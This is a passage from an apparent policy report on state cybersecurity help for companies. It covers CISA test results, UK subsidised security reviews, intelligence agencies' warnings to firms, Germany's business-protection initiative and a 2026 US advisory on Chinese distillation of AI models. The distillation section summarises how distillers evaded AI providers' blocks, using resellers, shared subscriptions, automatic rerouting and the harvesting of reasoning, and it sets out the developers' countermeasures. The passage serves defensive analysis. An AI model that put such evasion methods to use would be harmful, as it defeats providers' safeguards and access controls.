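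In fiscal 2022, CISA and the Coast Guard carried out 121 tests, and valid accounts again made up more than half of the entries. Between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2023, the share of entries that used valid accounts fell by ten percentage points, but the calculated number of such entries per 100 tests rose from about 63 to 94. Testers were finding more ways in of every kind, and the other kinds together grew faster. Cybersecurity Dive saw a "silver lining" in the fiscal 2023 decline, but these totals give little support for that. They don't prove that security got worse, because the Coast Guard joined during this period and its teams may have tried more routes or recorded them differently.

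Changes in how American organisations handled passwords also can't easily explain the jump in valid accounts from 11.8% in fiscal 2020 to 51.5% in fiscal 2021. The 2020 figure seems to be based on six entries. The mix of organisations may have changed too. CISA notes in its fiscal 2023 analysis that the number of tests varies by sector, and a year with more banks and fewer waterworks might produce quite different results. Analysts may also have changed how they labelled entries that involved more than one technique.

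The testers' methods after getting in changed less. In all three years, pass the hash made up between 26% and 30% of successful moves between computers, and valid accounts were the most common way to gain more privileges. According to CISA's own analyses, testers were already using valid accounts at later stages in fiscal 2020 and 2021. This contradicts the fiscal 2023 analysis, where CISA writes that in earlier years its testers had mainly used valid accounts to get in, and that in 2023 they also found chances to use them at later stages.

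The recurring findings show that basic weaknesses remain common among the organisations CISA tests, even after years of published warnings. They do not show that organisations ignored the advice. If CISA finds default passwords at three water utilities one year and at three different ones the next, the first three may all have changed theirs. To find out, CISA would have to test the same organisations again. The testers also influence the results, because they look for the easiest way in and are likely to try old accounts and default passwords early, knowing from experience that these often work. CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* cautions that the sample is too small to represent the country's varied sectors statistically.

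### What a test can miss

An organisation must agree to a test and can exclude systems it considers too fragile or too important to risk. Those may be the systems a real attacker most wants. Staff who know that testers are coming may also be more suspicious of odd emails that week than usual.

CISA also says that its testers do not directly imitate a particular adversary and do not want to take large amounts of data. So a test may show that an intruder could open a sensitive file, but not whether anyone would notice the intruder copying terabytes. That limit matters a good deal to a company whose most valuable secret is a very large file, such as an AI model's weights.

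Some attacks exploit weaknesses that a test of the victim's own network is unlikely to reveal. In 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into email accounts at the US State and Commerce Departments. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, and a flaw in Microsoft's code let the group use it to forge proof of identity. Testers could have checked every password at both departments without finding the problem, because it was in Microsoft's systems.

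The testers also have only about two weeks, and their report describes the network as it was then. An administrator who later sets up a new server with a default password may undo part of the work, and an attacker can wait for such a mistake. Routine scanning can catch some of these changes.

There are also far too few tests for every organisation to get one. At the fiscal 2023 rate, CISA and the Coast Guard would need more than 54 years to test each of the 7,791 organisations in the scanning study once. Fewer tests are available to private companies than that rate suggests, because some go to federal agencies and local governments, and CISA has lost staff since then. A company that CISA does not consider a high priority may therefore get only the scans and questionnaires, or have to pay a commercial firm to try to break into its network.

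## UK guidance and subsidised security reviews for technology firms

The British government is unlikely to send its own security testers to a start-up with 20 employees. It reaches such companies mainly through Secure Innovation, NPSA and NCSC's campaign for young technology firms. The campaign offers free guidance, an online questionnaire that produces a list of recommended actions, and a visit from a private security consultant, with the state paying five-sixths of the fee. Companies don't have to follow any of the advice. But when somebody buys a large stake in a company in a sensitive field, ministers can make following similar advice a legal condition of the deal.

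### Guidance for founders and investors

The campaign's main booklet for founders, NPSA's *Secure Innovation*, has five principles.

| Principle | What NPSA and NCSC advise |
|---|---|
| Know the threats | Consider who might want the technology: foreign states, competitors or criminals |
| Secure your environment | Make one board member responsible for security, list the most valuable assets, and limit access to the people who need it |
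| Secure your products | Design security into the product and decide how to protect the intellectual property |
| Secure your partnerships | Check investors, suppliers and collaborators, decide what to share and when, and write protections into contracts |
| Secure your growth | Screen new staff according to the risk of their role, plan for foreign travel and export controls, and test a plan for handling a breach |

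Much of this would fit any small company, but the advice on partnerships is more specific to firms that foreign states may want to copy. In one of the booklet's case studies, the engineering company Smiths (Harlow) accepted a takeover offer from an overseas investor and agreed to provide training and reveal technology in return for part of the price. Two years later, the investor had not completed the purchase and said it was having difficulty getting its home government's approval. By then Smiths had lost its licence to make military equipment for western powers because of the connection, and it was facing administration. The company had handed over the technology under contract, so a firewall would not have helped.

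The booklet also covers theft by insiders. The Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel recruited an employee of an American company to copy that company's source code for turbine controls. The American company lost more than $1 billion in shareholder equity and almost 700 jobs.

The government argues that even a small company can deter a foreign state, because states weigh the risk of getting caught against what they could gain. This is plausible when several companies have similar technology and the state can pick the easiest target. It is less convincing for a company with unique technology, since the state may try harder.

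*New guidance to drive secure innovation in the UK* describes a shorter Quick Start Guide for founders, with three steps of appointing a security lead, identifying the key assets and assessing the risks. Other publications cover foreign travel and background checks on prospective partners.

NPSA and NCSC publish a separate booklet for early-stage investors, whose shares can become worthless if a company's technology is stolen. Investors can also reach founders who would never visit a security agency's website. AlbionVC, a venture capital firm, recommends the campaign's questionnaire to start-ups as "an absolute must-have". NSSIF, the government's fund for technologies useful to national security, also refers companies to the campaign in its *Guidance*.

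The British campaign became the model for the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In October 2023 the heads of the five domestic intelligence agencies jointly presented the five principles at Stanford University, according to MI5's *Five Eyes launch drive to secure innovation* (2023). A year later, all five countries adopted the fuller guidance. Ken McCallum of MI5 said in the NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups* (2024) that consistent advice would make things easier for companies that work in several countries. The countries still publish their own versions. New Zealand's comes from its security intelligence service and cyber security centre. The Government of Canada's *Five Eyes intelligence partners launch shared security advice initiative for tech companies* (2024) includes researchers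 among those it aims to protect.

### The Personalised Action Plan

In April 2024 NPSA and NCSC added the Personalised Action Plan, a free online tool that tailors general guidance to one company. A founder answers 25 questions about the business and its current security, which takes five to ten minutes according to Cyber Exchange's *Secure Innovation Personalised Action Plan*. The tool then identifies gaps and recommends actions to take now. It is aimed at technology companies with up to 50 employees, although anyone can use it. Founders can answer "Unsure", but they have to finish in one sitting because the tool does not save partial answers.

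The plan can only be as good as the founder's answers. Staff at North Product Design, for example, did not realise that they weren't checking visitors' identification until two strangers were already inside the studio. Before that day, its managers might well have written on an online form that they controlled who came in.

Many companies have so few protections that even a basic list would help. The UK government's July 2025 press release, *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*, cited NPSA figures showing that 39% of companies had only one protective security or cyber measure and 55% did not screen new employees before hiring them. It does not identify the companies NPSA asked, so these figures may not describe technology start-ups.

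### How a security review works

To qualify for a Secure Innovation Security Review, a company must have fewer than 250 employees and be registered and trading in the UK. It must work in one of the sensitive areas listed under the National Security and Investment Act, which include AI, or in certain sectors favoured in the government's industrial strategy. It must also commit staff time, and possibly money, to improving its security. A company that has received more than £315,000 in certain small subsidies over three years does not qualify.

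Advertising for the scheme has sometimes overstated who is eligible. Business West, a business organisation in the west of England that helps to deliver the scheme, described it in *Why Every Business Should Consider a Secure Innovation Security Review* as "open to all businesses", including retailers and creative agencies. However, an ordinary clothes shop would fail the scheme's sector test.

The company applies to Innovate UK, which checks its eligibility and, if funding remains, sends an acceptance email with a list of approved reviewers. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*, each reviewer is a chartered security professional, a cyber adviser vetted by NCSC, or someone on a professional register of security engineers and specialists. Reviewers must also train with NPSA and NCSC on the review framework and pass a test. Innovate UK recommends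 choosing a reviewer within a week and discourages companies from asking several to compete for the job, since all follow the same framework.

Before the visit, the company sends the reviewer its application and does preparatory work based on the action plan. The reviewer then visits in person and assesses the company in six areas:

- who is responsible for security and how they make decisions
- security culture, including how staff handle sensitive information
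- risk management
- cyber security
- suppliers and partnerships
- how the company would manage an incident

The reviewer does not try to break into the network, so they may learn that employees use a second proof of identity to log in, but not whether a hacker could get around it. A company that wants a penetration test has to pay for one separately, and NCSC keeps a list of approved testers. NPSA does not recommend penetration tests of physical and personnel security.

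The reviewer writes a report with recommendations, which the company checks and signs off. The reviewer then bills Innovate UK £2,500 and the company £500. If the report is late and nobody has agreed an extension, Innovate UK withdraws its share. Only selected officials in the business department, Innovate UK, NPSA and NCSC may see the report, unless the company chooses to show it to others.

Six months later, the reviewer contacts the company again to see what has improved. The company must take part in this follow-up but need not have carried out any of the recommendations. For this reason, Innovate UK does not treat the review as a certificate and offers no logo, but it lets companies tell customers and investors that they have had a review.

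Reviewers have some reason to be lenient, because companies have to approve their reports. The reviews have no pass mark, which weakens this incentive, but a founder who plans to show the report to investors may still prefer a favourable one.

### What the reviews cost

The full price of £3,000 includes VAT, so a reviewer who charges VAT keeps £2,500. At an illustrative rate of £800 a day, that would pay for about three days' work, including preparation, the visit, the report and follow-up. The two experts who spent a day at North Product Design would have used two of those days on the visit alone.

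The first full round offered reviews to up to 500 companies, so the state's share could not exceed £1.25 million. Each company also gets a £300 voucher towards a Cyber Essentials certificate, adding at most £150,000. The maximum total of £1.4 million excludes the cost of running the scheme and training reviewers.

Applications for that round closed on 31 January 2026. The government has since extended the scheme, and a new round with more than 300 grants opened on 23 October 2026, so companies could not apply for almost nine months. The new round closes on 31 January 2027, or earlier if the money runs out. Innovate UK plans to take applications again in the next financial year and to continue until 2029, with up to 1,000 companies "in total". It is unclear whether that figure includes the first round. Grants for 1,000 companies would cost £2.5 million, or £2.8 million with vouchers.

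### What a 20-person AI start-up would get

Suppose a company with 20 employees trains AI models to read medical scans. It works from a shared office and keeps its models with a cloud provider. It qualifies for a subsidised security review because it is small and works on AI, provided it has not already received too much in small subsidies. The table shows who would pay for what.

| Item | Company pays | State pays |
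|---|---|---|
| Personalised Action Plan | Nothing | All |
| Visit, report and six-month follow-up | £500 | £2,500 |
| First level of Cyber Essentials, using the voucher | £20 to £200, plus VAT | £300 |
| The changes that the reviewer recommends | All | Nothing |

A newer offer, announced in November 2026 in DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026), cuts the price of Cyber Essentials by 75% for small and medium-sized companies, to between £80 and £125 plus VAT. This implies a full price of £320 to £500, so the voucher is the better deal only if the full price is below £400. The discount applies only to new certificates and ends in March 2027 or when the fund runs out, according to techUK's *Government launches package to support SMEs with cyber resilience* (2026). Companies can also use the voucher to renew. If the start-up picks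 the cheaper option, the review and the certificate will cost it no more than £625, plus VAT on the certificate.

The reviewer might find that all 20 employees and two former contractors can open the folder that holds the company's model weights. They might also find that nobody on the board is responsible for security, and that the founder is planning a detailed technical demonstration for an overseas fund whose background no one has checked. Based on the Secure Innovation guidance, the reviewer would recommend that the company close the contractors' accounts, limit the folder to the few engineers who need it, and make a director responsible for security. The company should also find out who is behind the fund and decide what to show it at each stage of the negotiations.

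Most of these steps take only staff time, and they would probably do more for this company than expensive equipment. But the company would not learn whether a skilled hacker could get into its cloud account, or whether one of the contractors had already copied the weights. The scheme would also be no use to a company with 250 or more employees that trains the most capable AI models.

### Take-up and feedback

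The government has said it will fund up to 500 reviews, but that limit does not show how many companies took part. Neither Innovate UK nor Business West gives a count of completed reviews on its pages about the scheme. The new round suggests that the government considers the scheme worth continuing.

The most quoted evidence comes from the pilot. The government dates the pilot to 2023, but the University of Bristol (2024) reported in late January 2024 that applications had just opened and would close on 31 March. After their reviews, 98% of participants said they knew enough to identify threats to their business, and the same share committed to further action. techUK's *Launch of the Secure Innovation Security Review Scheme* (2025) adds that 89% thought the £500 was good value. Moore Kingston Smith, an accounting and advisory firm that sells reviews under the scheme, uses the same percentages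 in its marketing.

None of them gives the number of respondents, but at least 44 people replied if the percentages are rounded to whole numbers and the same people answered both questions. No smaller group can produce both 98% and 89%. Forty-four would be a respectable sample for a pilot.

The questions are a bigger problem than the sample. Participants had chosen to apply, and they rated their own knowledge after a consultant had spent time with them. The published results include no score from before the review, so we can't tell how many already felt well informed. Committing to act is also much easier than changing the company's passwords.

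The press release announcing the first full round also quotes the security minister, Dan Jarvis, as saying that 98% of businesses report a *lack* of knowledge to identify threats. The release gives no source for the figure, which may be the pilot result stated in reverse.

Feedback on the first full round is more limited. In Business West's *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement*, participants say they wanted independent advice, better protection for their intellectual property, and evidence of good security to show customers. One company, Evoralis, praised its reviewer's knowledge. Business West was helping to run the scheme when it selected these comments, and it published no numbers or complaints. Intanify gives more concrete evidence, reporting that it introduced encrypted connections for remote work and monthly security reviews after its review.

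Better evidence may already exist, because the first round was due to finish in March 2026 and its six-month follow-ups should have ended by about September. Innovate UK says it uses the scheme's data to assess changes in behaviour. It could publish the share of recommendations that companies carried out, without naming the companies.

### When advice becomes a condition of a deal

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the government examine acquisitions that may threaten national security. In 17 sensitive areas, including AI, a buyer who wants more than 25% of a company must notify the government and wait for approval. In Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2024), the minister Abena Oppong-Asare confirms that the Act also covers acquisitions in every other sector, where notification is usually voluntary.

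After its review, the government can issue a final order, a legally binding decision that blocks a deal, reverses it, or allows it on certain conditions. Breaking the order is a criminal offence. In *Securing Innovation in an Epoch of Geopolitical Competition*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Neil Ashdown and Natasha Buckley found that the government was increasingly using these orders to make companies change their security instead of stopping deals. The changes focused on responsibility for security, staff vetting, and checks that the measures work.

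Suppose the overseas fund wants to buy 30% of the medical AI start-up. The reviewer had recommended appointing a director for security and screening new employees. A final order could require both and make the company pay an outsider to check that it complies. The first two measures would be much the same as the voluntary advice, but the outside check would fill the largest gap in the review scheme, which is that nobody can make a company act on the report.

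Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) describes the review process as a "black box" because the government does not publish decisions short of a final order and engages little with the parties during a review. The published orders show what the government demands in the cases it finds most troubling, but not how often companies improve their security beforehand to avoid an order.

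Ashdown and Buckley doubt that advice alone will change much. They argue that companies in a competitive market are unlikely to spend money on security unless the cost of not doing so is "immediate and unavoidable". A final order creates such a cost because the investment cannot lawfully go ahead unless the parties accept the conditions. But the government can impose conditions only when there is a deal to review, and a start-up that grows from its sales may never face one. Conditions can also come too late. Smiths (Harlow) agreed to reveal its technology before its buyer had completed the purchase, so conditions that took effect on completion would not have been in time.

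## Intelligence agencies as security advisers to companies

The consultants who carry out Britain's subsidised security reviews see only what a company shows them, but the intelligence agencies behind the scheme also watch the attackers. The agencies intercept hackers' messages, recruit people who work with them, and sometimes break into their computers. This lets them tell a company who is after its technology, how the attackers work, and occasionally that they are already inside its network.

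Intelligence agencies can learn of attacks by methods that would be illegal for a private consultant. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported an extreme case in 2018. In 2014, hackers from the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had got into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian state hacking group, and taken over a security camera in the corridor outside its office to see who came to work. When the group attacked the US State Department that November, the Dutch warned the Americans, who could then fight the intruders as they moved from computer to computer.

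Large technology companies also know a lot about hackers. Microsoft sees attacks on a huge number of customers and often names the groups responsible, but it rarely sees the messages in which officers tell their hackers whom to attack next.

### How a warning reaches a company

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, intercepts a message in which a foreign officer says he has an engineer's password for a chip designer's remote-access server and will copy the designs at the weekend. An analyst first has to notice the message, translate it and work out which company it concerns. American privacy rules restrict naming US companies in intelligence reports, so officials elsewhere in government may see only "a US company" and have to ask for the name.

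The agency then has to hide how it knows. If the warning quoted the message, the officer might learn that someone was reading his mail and change his habits, and the NSA would lose access to his later messages. So the agency writes a version that leaves out the source. If an ally intercepted the message, the ally normally has to agree before the warning goes out.

Officials then decide whether to release the warning. A 2013 executive order required US agencies to promptly produce unclassified reports of cyber threats to specific targets and pass them to those targets, while protecting sources and current operations. These aims conflict when even a carefully worded warning would reveal the source.

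The form of delivery determines how much detail survives, as the table shows for the invented chip designer.

| Form | What the company might learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Classified briefing to an employee with a security clearance | Which state is responsible, which account it has, and which designs it wants | The employee may not have permission to tell the engineers who run the server |
| Unclassified private call | To check one account, and any logins from certain internet addresses since 1 March | Without a reason, the company may not treat it as urgent |
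| Public advisory | That hackers are using stolen passwords against chip designers, and that a second proof of identity would stop them | The company does not learn that it is the target, and the hackers can read the advisory |

The warning arrives on the sixth day if the analyst takes two days, the rewriting takes one, getting the ally's consent takes two, and finding the right person at the company takes one. If the officer sent his message on a Wednesday, the designs are already gone by then.

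A prompt warning can also fail to reach the people who need to act on it. In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party, to say that Russian hackers had broken into at least one of its computers. The switchboard transferred him to a help desk technician, who was not sure that the caller worked for the FBI and made only a brief search. The agent kept calling, but the committee's leaders did not learn of the breach until about seven months after the first call. A visit from an agent with a badge might have prevented most of that delay.

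NCSC has automated the simplest warnings. Organisations that join its free Early Warning service register their internet addresses, and NCSC emails them when its data feeds show signs of an intrusion at one of those addresses. This is quick because nobody has to decide on each warning separately, but it works better for routine infections than for warnings like the officer's message.

### British and American arrangements

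| Body | Part of | What it offers | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPSA | MI5 | Advice on physical and personnel security | Critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors |
| NCSC | GCHQ | Cyber guidance, alerts and help with serious incidents | Anyone for guidance, nationally important organisations for direct help |
| Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | NSA | Free threat intelligence, scans of internet-facing systems, and a filter that blocks known malicious addresses | Companies with defence contracts or access to non-public defence information |
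| AI Security Center | NSA, within the Collaboration Center | Guidance on securing AI systems | National security users of AI and the companies that supply them |
| FBI | US Justice Department | Warnings to victims, briefings by local field offices, and membership networks such as InfraGard | Any company |

In Britain, NCSC and NPSA work together on Secure Innovation and on Trusted Research, their guidance for universities. An American company may hear from the NSA, the FBI and CISA about the same hackers. Some companies may find CISA easier to trust because it is not an intelligence agency, but it depends on other agencies for secret information. The FBI both investigates crimes and collects intelligence, so the agent who warns a company may also want its servers as evidence. Germany's BfV is closer to MI5 in that it has no police powers.

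An AI developer with a defence contract may qualify for the NSA's free services. The NSA also takes part in government reviews of new AI models.

The agencies have published advice on AI for everyone else. In November 2023, NCSC and CISA issued guidelines for developing AI systems securely, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. NCSC and CISA warned that an attacker could reproduce what a model does by getting its weights or by sending it many queries.

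In April 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center and its partners published advice on running AI systems built by others. They recommended keeping model weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network or in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that guards cryptographic keys. Guidance on protecting training data came in May 2025.

This advice is sensible, and a company can follow much of it without meeting a government official, but it is general. An engineer at a company that trains frontier models already knows that the weights need to be isolated. The hard part is isolating them while hundreds of colleagues and thousands of machines use them every day.

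### Advising companies while spying

The NSA and GCHQ spend much of their effort getting into other people's systems, sometimes those of the companies they advise. In February 2010 the Washington Post reported that Google was arranging for the NSA to help it analyse a break-in by Chinese hackers. In October 2013 the Post reported, using documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data as it travelled between Google's data centres. Google, which had not agreed to this, sped up its work to encrypt those links.

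The agencies also use software flaws to break into targets' computers. When an agency finds a flaw that the manufacturer does not know about, it can report it so that everyone gets a fix, or keep it secret for its own use. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. After somebody stole the tool that exploited it, the agency told Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world and disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England.

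The NSA's advice has also been suspect. The agency promoted a method of generating random numbers for encryption that became an official US standard in 2006. A year later, cryptographers showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a secret key that let them predict the numbers. NIST, the US standards laboratory, withdrew the method after the Snowden documents renewed suspicion of it.

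Defenders of the arrangement argue that people who break into systems know best how to protect them, and that a separate defensive agency would have to ask for intelligence that colleagues in the same agency can now share. The agencies have also published their procedures for deciding what to do with the security flaws they find.

Under the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that finds a new flaw submits it for review. Officials from about ten departments and agencies, including commerce and homeland security, decide whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. They weigh its value for intelligence, trade and relations with allies against how widely people use the product and how much harm an attacker could do. They vote if they can't reach a consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.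 Each year they reconsider any flaw they have kept secret. The charter exempts some flaws, such as those covered by agreements with foreign partners.

GCHQ published its own process for deciding whether to report a security flaw or keep it secret in November 2018. By default GCHQ reports a flaw, and its experts have to make the case for keeping one. The chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chairs the committee that oversees these decisions, and the hardest cases can go to the foreign secretary. GCHQ reviews the flaws it keeps at least once a year.

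These procedures give defenders a say, but outsiders can see few of the results. The NSA said in 2015 that it had reported more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. It did not say how long it had used them first, so the figure may include flaws it had exploited for years. The US government later revealed that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that it had considered in earlier years and presumably kept secret. It has not published how many it still holds.

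The conflict matters more to a company when it hands over information than when it receives advice. Its engineers can judge for themselves whether physical security keys are a good idea, but they can't check what an agency does with a diagram of their network. The UK has dealt with part of this problem through an agreement between NCSC and the data protection regulator, the ICO. Without a company's consent, NCSC will not pass on what the company tells it in confidence about an incident. The agreement does not restrict what GCHQ's intelligence staff may learn.

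### The advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published the warning *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

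According to the agencies, since at least late 2024 these companies had used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where the requests came from, shared premium subscriptions among teams, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. They especially wanted the models' written reasoning, because it gives a student model more to learn from than the final answer does.

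Some details in the advisory look wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek used a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September, both after the stated period. R1 had already come out in January. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, which may explain some of the list. The 18 models that Moonshot allegedly used include "Nano Banana" and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, which are the same model, and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gave away under a licence that lets anyone build on it. The central allegation may still be right, since the developers had reported the same thing from their own records, but outsiders can check little of the advisory because the evidence behind it is secret.

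Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that China called the claims "unfounded accusations". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the American developers themselves face lawsuits for training on copyrighted work. Elon Musk has admitted in court that xAI trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

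The agencies urged American developers to take three steps at once:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and usage, such as a new subscription that immediately reaches its limit.
- Subtly change the answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less to them.
- Share information with other developers, cloud providers and resellers, because each sees only part of a campaign.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* describes one warning sign, an account that runs day and night without the pauses of a human user. A developer can give suspicious users shallower reasoning or quietly move them to a weaker model. These measures could hurt innocent customers, who would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, since otherwise they might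 publish test results for the wrong model.

Most of the early information went from the companies to the government. OpenAI and Microsoft were already banning suspected distillers in early 2025. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it traced to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). That month OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In a 23 April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made similar accusations (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). PC Gamer reported that the administration would share what it knew with the developers. Tom Uren, a cybersecurity columnist, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories (*U.S. Vows to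 Fight Distillation Attacks*).

The public advisory came 197 days after Anthropic's report. It added three companies to Anthropic's original list, covered several developers, and included the government's judgement that Beijing probably knew. The agencies may have given the developers more information in private, so the 197 days measures only how long the public waited. WaterISAC, which passes security warnings to American water utilities, posted the advisory two days later, although few utilities have AI models at risk of being copied.

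Developers strengthened their defences that autumn. Anthropic announced on 12 October that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*). The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company had restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts, added a classifier (a program that spots extraction attempts), and banned or limited persistent offenders. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and that the classifier's false alarm rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to single requests, the classifier could wrongly flag up to 10,000 of every ten million innocent ones.

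OpenAI tested whether automated attackers could recover a model's hidden reasoning. On average, they succeeded in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra as first released and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model with stronger protection (*Combatting adversarial distillation*).

The companies made these measurements themselves, and the timing does not prove that the advisory prompted the work. Both companies had been fighting distillation for months and lose money to it, so they already had reason to act. The defences also focus on reasoning. Distillers can still buy logs of ordinary customers' conversations with the models, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes, and developers cannot block those conversations retroactively.

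Distillation means training a different model on the answers of a developer's model, so that it learns some of the original's abilities. The weights stay on the developer's servers. Someone who steals the weights has the original model, with all its abilities, and needs no further access to the developer's service. Distillation and weight theft therefore need different defences. Better vetting of employees guards against one of them copying the weights, but does not stop a customer from distilling the model by asking it a million questions. The advisory's three steps are of little help against weight theft, because checking accounts and limiting usage do not stop an employee from copying the weights.

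### The law on sharing threat information

Rival companies that pool information about customers take a legal risk. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic swapped lists of suspicious accounts and all refused to serve them, a refused customer could accuse them of collusion. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government. (People often call the law "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency.)

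The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since revived it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026, leaving two gaps in its protection (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035 and add definitions for AI, and 35 business associations want Congress to keep that provision (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal, insisting that Congress also bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

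On 3 December 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a spending bill that might also include the defence bill, but senators were still negotiating and he had not released the text (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). The Act was due to expire eight days later.

A lapse would not forbid sharing, and the evidence so far suggests that established exchanges would continue. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have deterred newcomers, which would include AI developers that have only recently begun to cooperate.

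Even a renewed Act may not cover distillation well. Congress's definition of a cyber threat excludes any action that only violates a consumer's terms of service. Distillers who use fake accounts or stolen payment cards do more than that, but one who pays for an ordinary subscription and shares it with colleagues may not. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would "absolutely" update them to include distillation.

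## Germany's partnership between security agencies and business associations

CISA's advisers and Britain's security reviewers deal directly with each company, but much of the German government's advice goes first to business associations and chambers of commerce, which pass it on to their members. Germans call this work *Wirtschaftsschutz*, or "protection of the economy". Since 2016 the security agencies and the associations have run it together as the Initiative Wirtschaftsschutz.

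### What Wirtschaftsschutz means

For its first ten years, the initiative had no official definition of *Wirtschaftsschutz*. The federal government's *Nationale Wirtschaftsschutzstrategie* (2026), a national strategy sent to parliament, provided one in March 2026. It defines Wirtschaftsschutz as state support that helps German companies protect their supply chains and research against physical, digital and hybrid threats, especially espionage and sabotage. Hybrid threats are a foreign state's mix of hostile methods short of military attack. Companies remain responsible for their own security, and the agencies offer "help for self-help", mostly information.

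The government distinguishes this from *Wirtschaftssicherheit* (economic security), which also covers issues such as dependence on foreign raw materials. English translations blur this distinction. The interior ministry (BMI) page *Counterintelligence, Economic Security and Security of Classified Material* calls the initiative the "Economic Security Initiative".

German officials also distinguish between spying for a foreign state, which the domestic intelligence service handles, and spying by a competitor, which the police handle. A company that finds its drawings copied rarely knows which kind it is facing, so the agencies have good reason to advise companies jointly.

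### Who belongs to the initiative

| Member | What it is |
|---|---|
| BfV | Domestic intelligence service |
| BKA | Federal criminal police |
| BND | Foreign intelligence service |
| BSI | Federal Office for Information Security, a civilian cyber security agency |
| BBK | Federal office for civil protection and disaster assistance |
| BDI | Federation of industry associations |
| DIHK | Umbrella body of the regional chambers of industry and commerce |
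| VSW | Association for corporate security |
| BDSW | Trade association of the private security industry |

The Federal Chancellery, which oversees the BND, also takes part. The initiative's corporate security association was originally ASW, but the government's 2026 list has VSW. BDSW was a co-founder, according to Euro Security's *BDSW welcomes key points for the further development* (2024). BDSW's members sell guarding and other security services, so they may profit when the initiative persuades a company to spend more on security. The government wants them involved because they already work for small companies that have no security department.

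A coordinating committee sets priorities and approves action plans, and a second committee carries them out, using temporary working groups where necessary. A junior minister in the interior ministry coordinates the work across government.

### How advice travels

Suppose the BfV notices that a foreign intelligence service, posing as a recruitment agency, is paying engineers at machine-tool makers for "market reports". The BfV writes an unclassified notice that describes the approach and recommends what to tell staff. BDI's members are associations, so it sends the notice to the machine builders' association, which emails its member companies. DIHK sends it to the regional chambers, and one of them prints a summary in its newsletter. Someone at each company then has to read the message, realise that it concerns the engineers, and warn them.

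The trade press and state governments also pass on advice. In July 2016, Wohnungswirtschaft heute (2016), a magazine for housing companies, reported an offer of help from the BfV's vice-president and invited readers to visit the initiative's website. Baden-Württemberg's business portal calls the website the central part of the initiative because it brings together the offers of all the security agencies (Wirtschaft Digital BW's *Economic protection initiative*).

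| Product | Who provides it | What a company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Security notices and information sheets | BfV | Written warnings about current methods, with advice |
| Sector discussion groups | BfV | Talks with officials and other companies in the same industry |
| Joint security briefings | BfV, BND, BSI, BKA and BBK, with the associations' help | An overview of current threats from each agency |
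| Contact points | Each security agency | One place to ask questions or report a suspicion |
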